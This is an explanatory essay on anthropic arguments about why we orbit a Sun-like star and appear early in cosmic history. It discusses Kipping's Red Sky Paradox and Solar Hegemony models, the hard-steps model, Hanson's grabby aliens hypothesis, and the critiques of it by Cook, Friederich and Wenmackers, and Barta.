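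Kipping (2021), in *Formulation & Resolutions of the Red Sky Paradox*, gave the puzzle its name: if red dwarfs are so common and long-lived, why don't we see a red sun in our sky? Kipping objects to weighting stars directly by lifetime. If 5% of planets around Sun-like stars develop intelligent life, and red dwarfs live 100 times longer, the same rule would give red dwarf planets a probability of 500%. Kipping instead uses

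probability = 1 − e^(−λT)

where λ is the rate at which intelligence arises and T is the time available. The probability grows in proportion to T when intelligence is rare, and levels off at 100% when it is almost certain. This is the right correction for counting planets on which intelligence ever appears. If observers persist once they have appeared, and we count all of them over time, a longer-lived planet still deserves more weight.

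Kipping's Sun-like group spans 0.55 to 1.6 solar masses and has an average lifetime of 31 billion years. Red dwarfs are about five times as common and last about 20 times as long. If intelligence arises quickly wherever it can, nearly every planet produces it, so only the numbers of stars matter and our chance of orbiting a Sun-like star is 1 in 6. If intelligence is rare, lifetimes matter too, and the chance falls to 1 in 100.

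Kipping doubts the fast case, partly because intelligence took 4.4 billion years to appear on Earth, but the paper's own analysis gives that argument little support. In that analysis, λ has a 50% chance of exceeding 0.26 per billion years, and at that rate more than 99.9% of planets with 31 billion years available would develop intelligence. The lack of any sign of aliens and the possibility that advanced life requires several hard steps are better reasons to doubt the fast case.

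Besides luck, Kipping lists three explanations, which could also work together. In the slow case, any one of them would make Sun-like stars at least as likely as red dwarfs if it were strong enough:

- Intelligence arises about 100 times more slowly on red dwarf planets.
- Red dwarf planets have less than a fifth of the time that planets of Sun-like stars have, or about 6 billion years.
- Habitable planets are about 100 times rarer around red dwarfs.

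### Kipping's test of the explanations

In *Solar Hegemony* (2025), Kipping examined together why we live 13.8 billion years after the Big Bang and why we orbit a star as massive as the Sun. He considered two explanations, a mass cutoff and a fixed window.

Kipping simulated a million stars with realistic birth dates and masses, then stepped through cosmic history 0.1 billion years at a time. At each step, a star counted as a possible home for observers if its mass was above the cutoff, it had been burning steadily for at least 3 billion years, and neither its life nor the window had ended. The 3 billion years represent the time multicellular life took to appear on Earth.

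The simulation ran for 2,115 combinations of cutoff and window. For each, Kipping calculated the probability of our date, then the probability of the Sun's mass among the stars that qualified at that date. Multiplying the two avoids counting the same improbability twice, because our date is less improbable for an observer orbiting a short-lived star.

Before seeing the data, Kipping treated every cutoff between 0.08 and 1 solar masses as equally likely. He allowed the window to be anything from 4.5 billion to 10 trillion years, with equal weight on equal steps in its logarithm. Averaging the probability of the data over these ranges gives each model a single score. The ratio of two models' scores is a Bayes factor, which measures how much more probable the data are under one model than the other.

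| Model | Mass cutoff (2 sigma) | Window, in billions of years (2 sigma) | Bayes factor against luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luck (neither) | none | none | 1 |
| Window only | none | below 210 | about 49 |
| Cutoff only | above 0.59 | none | about 1,600 |
| Both | above 0.45 | below 7,600 | about 1,600 |
| Cutoff, with the window set at 10 | above 0.34 | 10 | about 2,050 |

The limits given here come from the paper's text, because its summary table appears to swap the window entries for the "cutoff only" and "both" models. The odds favor the cutoff-only model over luck by 1,597 to 1, and the window-only model over luck by 33 to 1. Adding a window to the cutoff barely improves on the cutoff alone.

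Kipping prefers the last model because a 10-billion-year window agrees with estimates of how long planets stay geologically active. This model also gives the weakest limit on the cutoff, but a cutoff above 0.34 solar masses still excludes about two thirds of all stars. At the looser 1-sigma level, the cutoff is above 0.74 solar masses, which excludes every red dwarf and many of the orange stars between red dwarfs and the Sun.

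### How far to trust the result

The factor of 33 is less decisive than it looks because the window-only model spread its probability over windows of up to 10 trillion years, most of which make our existence at the present date unlikely. Kipping set the window at 10 billion years for the model with a cutoff, but did not report a score for a 10-billion-year window without a cutoff.

If every planet has about the same time available, a cutoff makes our star less surprising only by removing other stars from the count. By a rough calculation, a cutoff at 0.6 solar masses removes seven eighths of the stars in a standard distribution of stellar masses, which improves the fit about eightfold. Averaging over all of Kipping's cutoffs gives a factor of about 10. Most of the evidence against luck is therefore evidence that red dwarf planets don't all produce observers for trillions of years, which a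 short window explains almost as well as a cutoff does. The evidence for adding a cutoff to a short window is only about ten to one.

The luck model is also extreme, because every red dwarf planet in it can have observers for as long as its star shines. If only 1 in 100 could, total habitable time would fall about ninetyfold and the 1,600 to 1 ratio would shrink to less than 20 to 1, without any cutoff or window. Kipping did not test such a model, although it fits the physical evidence at least as well as a sharp cutoff does.

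Brewer and colleagues show that we learn little from one observation when the share of observers around each type of star is unknown. In their example, someone knows nothing about the populations of Wales and the United States except that she was born in Wales. If she began by treating every possible Welsh share of the combined population as equally likely, her probability that Wales has the larger population rises only from 50% to 75%. The same arithmetic applies to Sun-like stars and red dwarfs. They also find that we can learn about when observers arise around red dwarfs from the time at which we exist only if we assume that life develops on a similar schedule around both kinds of star.

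Kipping's results also depend on the starting assumptions. Treating all cutoff masses as equally likely puts 57% of the initial weight on cutoffs within the red dwarf range. Giving equal weight to equal steps in the logarithm of mass, as Kipping does for the window, would put 80% there and lower the limits on the cutoff. Much of the support for a cutoff comes from values just below the Sun's mass, because narrowing the group to stars more like our own always makes us look more typical. Such cutoffs would exclude orange stars, though the hazards of red dwarfs give us little reason to doubt that orange stars can host life.

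Kipping warns that a Bayes factor is not the odds that a hypothesis is true. To get those odds, we multiply it by the odds we gave the hypothesis beforehand. Someone who thought a cutoff and luck equally likely should now favour a cutoff by 1,600 to 1, while someone who started at 1,000 to 1 against it should favour it by only 1.6 to 1.

Kipping notes that one might even start with a strong preference for a universe in which all stars have observers, because it would contain so many more observers, but calls this preference dogmatic because hardly any data could overturn it. The preference follows from SIA, however, and under SIA it entirely cancels the evidence from which star we orbit and when we exist.

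## Applying a lifetime limit: the grabby aliens model (2021)

Loeb and colleagues count every habitable year equally, so a planet that lasts ten times as long gets ten times the weight. Hanson and colleagues argue that extra time matters far more. If advanced life needs several improbable steps, a planet that lasts ten times as long can be a thousand or a million times as likely to produce it. Hanson and colleagues' results therefore depend even more on which long-lived planets they count.

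### Hard steps

The grabby aliens model builds on the hard-steps model, which the physicist Brandon Carter proposed in 1983. A hard step is an event that must happen before advanced life can appear, but that would usually take much longer than a planet stays habitable. The origin of life and the first complex cells are common candidates.

If a step takes a time a on average, and a planet has a much shorter time T, the chance of completing the step is about T/a. With n steps, all of them must happen within T and in the right order, which is one of n! possible orders (n! means 1 × 2 × … × n). The chance of completing them all is therefore about

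Tⁿ / (n! × a₁ × a₂ × … × aₙ)

If there are three steps, each taking 100 billion years on average, a planet with 5 billion years has about a 1 in 48,000 chance of completing them, and one with 10 billion years has about a 1 in 6,000 chance. Doubling the time multiplies the chance by eight for any three hard steps.

Medical researchers have used the same mathematics since 1953 to model cancer, which typically needs six or seven rare mutations in one cell. The power law holds for cancer, but it's much less certain that evolution works the same way.

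On the rare planets that succeed, each hard step takes T/(n + 1) on average, and the time left over at the end averages the same. Carter's later paper *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (2007) puts the average finish at n/(n + 1) of the time available. Humanity appeared about 4.5 billion years into Earth's 5.5 billion habitable years, which suggests four or five steps. Hanson and colleagues get 3.9 steps from the 1.1 billion years they think Earth has left, and 12.5 from the 0.4 billion years that life took to appear. They take 6 as their middle estimate and treat 3 to 12 as plausible. Each interval is a single random draw from one planet, so the true number could easily lie outside that range.

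There may be no hard steps. *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (Mills, Macalady and colleagues, 2024) proposes that each stage of evolution had to wait until Earth's surface became suitable for it, and was then reasonably likely. In that case the power law would have no basis, but red dwarfs could still have an advantage. *Role of stellar physics in regulating the critical steps for life* (2018) describes a "long fuse" model in which every step is likely but slow. Under this model, intelligence depends mainly on having enough time, so the longest-lived stars suit it best.

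### The arrival equation

Hanson and colleagues calculate how the arrivals of advanced life are spread over cosmic history. The density of arrivals at date t is

α(t) = q ∫ (t − b)ⁿ⁻¹ × ϱ(b) × [H(L̄) − H(t − b)] db

The integral runs over the birth dates b of all stars young enough to matter, meaning those born less than L̄ before t. The terms are:

- (t − b)ⁿ⁻¹, the relative chance per year that a planet of age t − b produces advanced life. It is proportional to the rate at which Tⁿ grows.
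- ϱ(b), the rate at which stars suitable for advanced life form.
- H(L), the share of planets with habitable lifetimes below L. The bracket therefore counts planets that are still habitable at age t − b but have lifetimes below the limit L̄.
- q, a constant that makes the total equal 1.

When n = 1, the first term is the same at every age, which matches the constant rate in Loeb's calculation. When n = 6, a planet is 32 times as likely to produce advanced life in a given year at 10 billion years old as at 5 billion.

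The lifetime limit has such a large effect because long-lived planets are both more common and more productive. Hanson and colleagues approximate H as proportional to the square root of L. A planet with lifetime L produces advanced life with a chance proportional to Lⁿ, so adding up all planets below the limit gives

total arrivals ∝ L̄^(n + 0.5)

With n = 3, raising the limit from 10 to 100 billion years multiplies total arrivals by 10^3.5, or about 3,200. With n = 1 it multiplies them by 32, and with n = 6 by 3.2 million.

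Long-lived planets would still produce most civilizations even if only a small fraction of them were habitable. If one in a hundred of the planets lasting between 10 and 100 billion years is habitable, that group produces 32 times as many civilizations as all the shorter-lived planets combined. With the lifetime limit at 20 trillion years, the ratio is about 360 to one even if only one in a billion of the long-lived planets is habitable.

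That last figure assumes the steps stay hard even for a planet with trillions of years, and they may not. If each of the three steps takes 100 billion years on average, nearly every planet that lasts trillions of years completes them all, and more time adds almost nothing. The long-lived planets then outproduce the others by about 1.7 million to one before any discount, instead of 360 billion to one. They would no longer come out ahead if only one in a billion of them counted, but if one in a hundred did, they would still lead by about 17,000 to one.

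### How early we look

Hanson and colleagues highlight three combinations of steps and limits for which humanity ranks in roughly the first 10% of arrivals. All three assume that the formation of suitable stars peaks 12 billion years after the Big Bang. Overall star formation peaked at about 4 billion years, but they use the later date because supernovae and other explosions may have made early galaxies too dangerous for complex life.

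The last two columns below come from solving their equation with each peak, using their middle value for how fast star formation fades and no extra weight for heavier stars.

| Hard steps | Limit (billion years) | Rank reported | Rank with peak at 12 billion years | Rank with peak at 4 billion years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 10 | below 10.6% | 9% | 47% |
| 3 | 15 | below 10% | 7% | 35% |
| 2 | 20 | below 8.4% | 8% | 33% |
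| 3 | 100 | below 1% | 0.05% | 0.3% |

Hanson and colleagues say that an earlier peak reduces the conflict only modestly. That is true for a limit of 100 billion years, where we look very early with either peak. But at the three tight limits, nearly all of the apparent earliness comes from the late peak. If most early stars were suitable, a limit of 10 to 20 billion years would leave little earliness to explain.

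Their cube-of-mass weighting, which favours heavier stars, does little to raise our rank. Since lifetime in their model scales as the inverse cube of mass, the weighting is equivalent to dividing by the lifetime. This lowers the exponent in the formula for total arrivals by one, as removing one hard step would. Raising the limit from 10 to 100 billion years at n = 3 then multiplies arrivals by about 320 instead of 3,200. Our rank stays below 1% for any limit above a trillion years when n is more than 1.5. With two steps and a limit of 20 billion years, the weighting raises the highest reported rank only from 8.4% to 12.4%.

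Hanson and colleagues conclude that explaining our early arrival by arguing that red dwarf planets are unsuitable for advanced life requires excluding nearly all small stars. Limiting how long any planet stays habitable would also work, since no planet would then have the extra time for advanced life to evolve, but their model excludes long-lived planets instead of shortening their lifetimes.

If planets last as long as their stars, a limit of 50 billion years therefore acts like a mass cutoff near 0.58 solar masses, which removes nearly all red dwarfs. Under the same assumption, the 10-billion-year limit in the first row of the table would remove every star lighter than the Sun. If planets last only half as long as their stars, as Earth roughly will, the cutoff for the 50-billion-year limit drops to about 0.46 solar masses.

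Ending every planet's habitability at 10 billion years amounts to a fixed window, which helps to explain why we appeared when we did, but not why we orbit a star as large as the Sun. With six hard steps and the earlier peak, this cutoff puts our date at about the 37th percentile, compared with the 47th when the longer-lived planets are excluded instead. But under this cutoff, more than 99% of civilizations would arise around stars smaller than the Sun.

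### The deadline

Hanson and colleagues keep the assumption that some planets stay habitable for trillions of years, and explain why we appeared so early by proposing a deadline. They suppose that some civilizations, which they call grabby, expand at the same speed, visibly change the regions they control and prevent new civilizations from arising there. Once grabby civilizations fill the universe, no new ones can arise. A red dwarf planet that could have stayed habitable for 10 trillion years can therefore produce a civilization only before they arrive, so the distant future doesn't count when judging how early we appeared.

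The model needs three numbers:

- The number of hard steps, estimated from Earth's history. This becomes the power at which the chance of a grabby civilization arising in a large region grows with time.
- How often grabby civilizations arise, estimated by assuming that our date is typical of the dates at which they begin.
- How fast they expand, estimated from the fact that we see none. A slow civilization would be visible long before it arrived. A civilization expanding at close to the speed of light arrives soon after its light does, so few observers have time to see it coming.

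According to estimates from the grabby aliens model, grabby civilizations already control 40% to 50% of the universe, and we could meet them in 200 million to 2 billion years.

Hanson and colleagues' main argument for a deadline over a strict lifetime limit is that it works for any kind of life. Flares, tidal locking and lost atmospheres rule out red dwarfs only if advanced life must follow a path much like Earth's. They point to ocean worlds, which they think are common and mostly immune to these problems. The argument is somewhat convincing for early water loss. An Earth-mass planet that is 1% water has more than 40 times as much water as Earth, so it could lose dozens of Earth oceans while its star is young and bright and still have some left. But ocean worlds would have to produce civilizations that can travel between stars, and nobody knows whether life without dry land can do that.

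The deadline also leaves the Sun's age unexplained. With many hard steps, most civilizations that exist by now should have arisen on planets older than Earth, where life has had more time to complete those steps. For lifetime limits above about 20 billion years, Hanson and colleagues find that fewer than 10% of these civilizations orbit stars born as late as the Sun, unless there are about four steps or fewer. They suggest either a low number of steps or panspermia, in which life completes some steps on an older planet before spreading to a younger one.

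### Short lifetimes or a deadline?

Tristan Cook rebuilt the model with uncertainty about all its parameters and found that whether grabby civilizations are likely depends on how we reason from our own existence. Under the self-indication assumption (SIA), they almost certainly exist in the part of the universe we could ever reach, whether or not red dwarf planets are habitable. Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), Cook is about 85% confident that they don't. Short habitable lifetimes, like a deadline set by grabby civilizations, make the date of our arrival typical. They are the better explanation because they also account for why our planet is short-lived.

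The SSA result reverses if long-lived planets are known to be habitable. Cook's probability that we are alone in the observable universe falls to about 30% if some planets are certain to stay habitable for at least 20 billion years, and to about 10% if the minimum is 50 billion years.

Cook also objects to how Hanson and colleagues estimate the number of hard steps. They use Earth's remaining time, which compares us only with civilizations on planets that last about as long as Earth, and among those we are not especially early. The argument that we are early compares us with all civilizations. If we use that larger group for both, finding ourselves on a short-lived planet is strong evidence that either the number of steps or the longest lifetime is small.

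Robin Hanson replied in *Cook's Critique of Our Earliness Argument* (2022) that this restates the original claim, since without a deadline either the number of hard steps or the longest habitable lifetime has to be small. He also blamed Cook's starting assumptions. Cook's three priors for the number of hard steps have medians of 0, 1 and 3, and the main prior for the longest habitable lifetime has a median of about 10 billion years. When Cook tried a median of 500 billion years, updating on the evidence still lowered it to 7 billion. Hanson answered that 60% of the resulting probability was on universes with too few grabby civilizations to create a deadline.

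Hanson separates two reasons why our planet's short life favours a low limit. First, a low limit leaves fewer planets for us to be on, which makes ours ten times less surprising for every hundredfold cut in the limit. Second, under the power law, a planet that lasts 4,000 times as long is 4,000 times as likely to produce a civilization when n = 1. Hanson says eight million times as likely when n = 2. The correct figure is 4,000 squared, or 16 million, but the error only understates the effect. Hanson argues that a deadline cancels this second, much larger effect because no planet can use the extra time.

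Cook answered that the deadline cancels only part of the advantage of long-lived planets. If the universe became habitable 5 billion years after the Big Bang and the deadline falls at 20 billion, some planets get 15 billion years, about three times as long as Earth. With n steps, those planets are 3ⁿ times as likely as Earth to produce a civilization, or 27 times as likely with three steps and 729 times with six. In one of Cook's examples, with seven steps that each take about a trillion years, a trillion-year lifetime limit with a deadline explains our situation 10,000 times less well than a 10-billion-year limit without one.

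A deadline removes most of the problem created by trillion-year planets, but a short limit still fits better under SSA. Grabby civilizations are the better explanation only if one is already fairly sure that many planets far outlast Earth. The physical evidence doesn't support that confidence, since interior cooling might end habitability on most planets at around 10 billion years.

### The comparison with the Doomsday argument

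In *The future of intelligence in the Universe*, Friederich and Wenmackers (2023) object to the form of the inference. They compare it to the Doomsday argument, according to which humanity will probably end soon because we would otherwise be improbably early among all the humans who will ever live.

Suppose that 1,000 civilizations ever arise if there is a deadline, and a million if there isn't. We are certain to be among the first 1,000 in the first case, but have only a 1 in 1,000 chance in the second, so our early date favours the deadline by 1,000 to 1. But someone who began at a million to one against the deadline should still reject it, at odds of 1,000 to 1. Friederich and Wenmackers argue that we have no good way to choose the starting odds. Those odds would have to come from someone who knows which stars have habitable planets and for how long, but not when in cosmic history they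 live, and nobody has ever been in that position.

They also expect the starting odds to be low, because the hypothesis combines several assumptions. Civilizations must be able to expand quickly and survive for a very long time, visibly change what they control, and stop others from arising. An expanding civilization that hoped to coexist with others might prefer to stay hidden. That possibility weakens the specific model more than the general idea of a deadline, since even a civilization we couldn't see might prevent others from arising.

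Grabby civilizations would presumably contain far more observers than civilizations like ours. If we count those observers, finding ourselves outside a grabby civilization is evidence against the hypothesis. Barta (2023) develops this further objection in *The Grabby Alien Observer Paradox*. Hanson and colleagues avoid it by comparing only the dates at which civilizations begin. Barta replies that if we can leave out grabby observers because we aren't among them, we can leave out red dwarf observers for the same reason, and then there is no early arrival to explain.

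Barta's objection is hard to answer under SSA. Brewer and colleagues require a reference class large enough for the question being asked, and a class that excludes grabby observers looks too small for asking whether the future will be full of them. One could still assume that grabby observers are unconscious machines, or that they are few in number, but either assumption needs its own defence.

### Why this star?

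Even a successful deadline explains only when we live, not which star we orbit. In *Solar Hegemony*, Kipping tested a simple version in which no observers can arise anywhere after a certain date. The best-fitting deadlines were less than 310 billion years after the Big Bang, but the model explained our date and star together only about half as well as a fixed window did. By Kipping's scores, the deadline did about 23 times better than luck, but a mass cutoff did about 69 times better than the deadline.

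The test is somewhat unfair to the grabby aliens model because it allowed deadlines hundreds of billions of years away, while Hanson and colleagues expect one within a few billion years. Such late deadlines poorly explain why we appeared when we did. But an earlier deadline wouldn't explain why we orbit a Sun-like star, because red dwarfs already outnumber Sun-like stars. Hard steps can make our star even harder to explain, since planets of small stars can use all the time before the deadline, while planets of Sun-like stars may become uninhabitable first.

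In *Kipping on Grabby Aliens* (2024), Hanson concedes that it is "modestly surprising" to find ourselves orbiting a star as large as the Sun. His partial answer is that planets of small stars may support less biological activity, which could offset their longer lifetimes if hard steps are real. If each step happens at a rate proportional to the amount of life on the planet, then a planet with a third of Earth's biological activity and three times as long has the same chance as Earth of completing the steps, however many there are.
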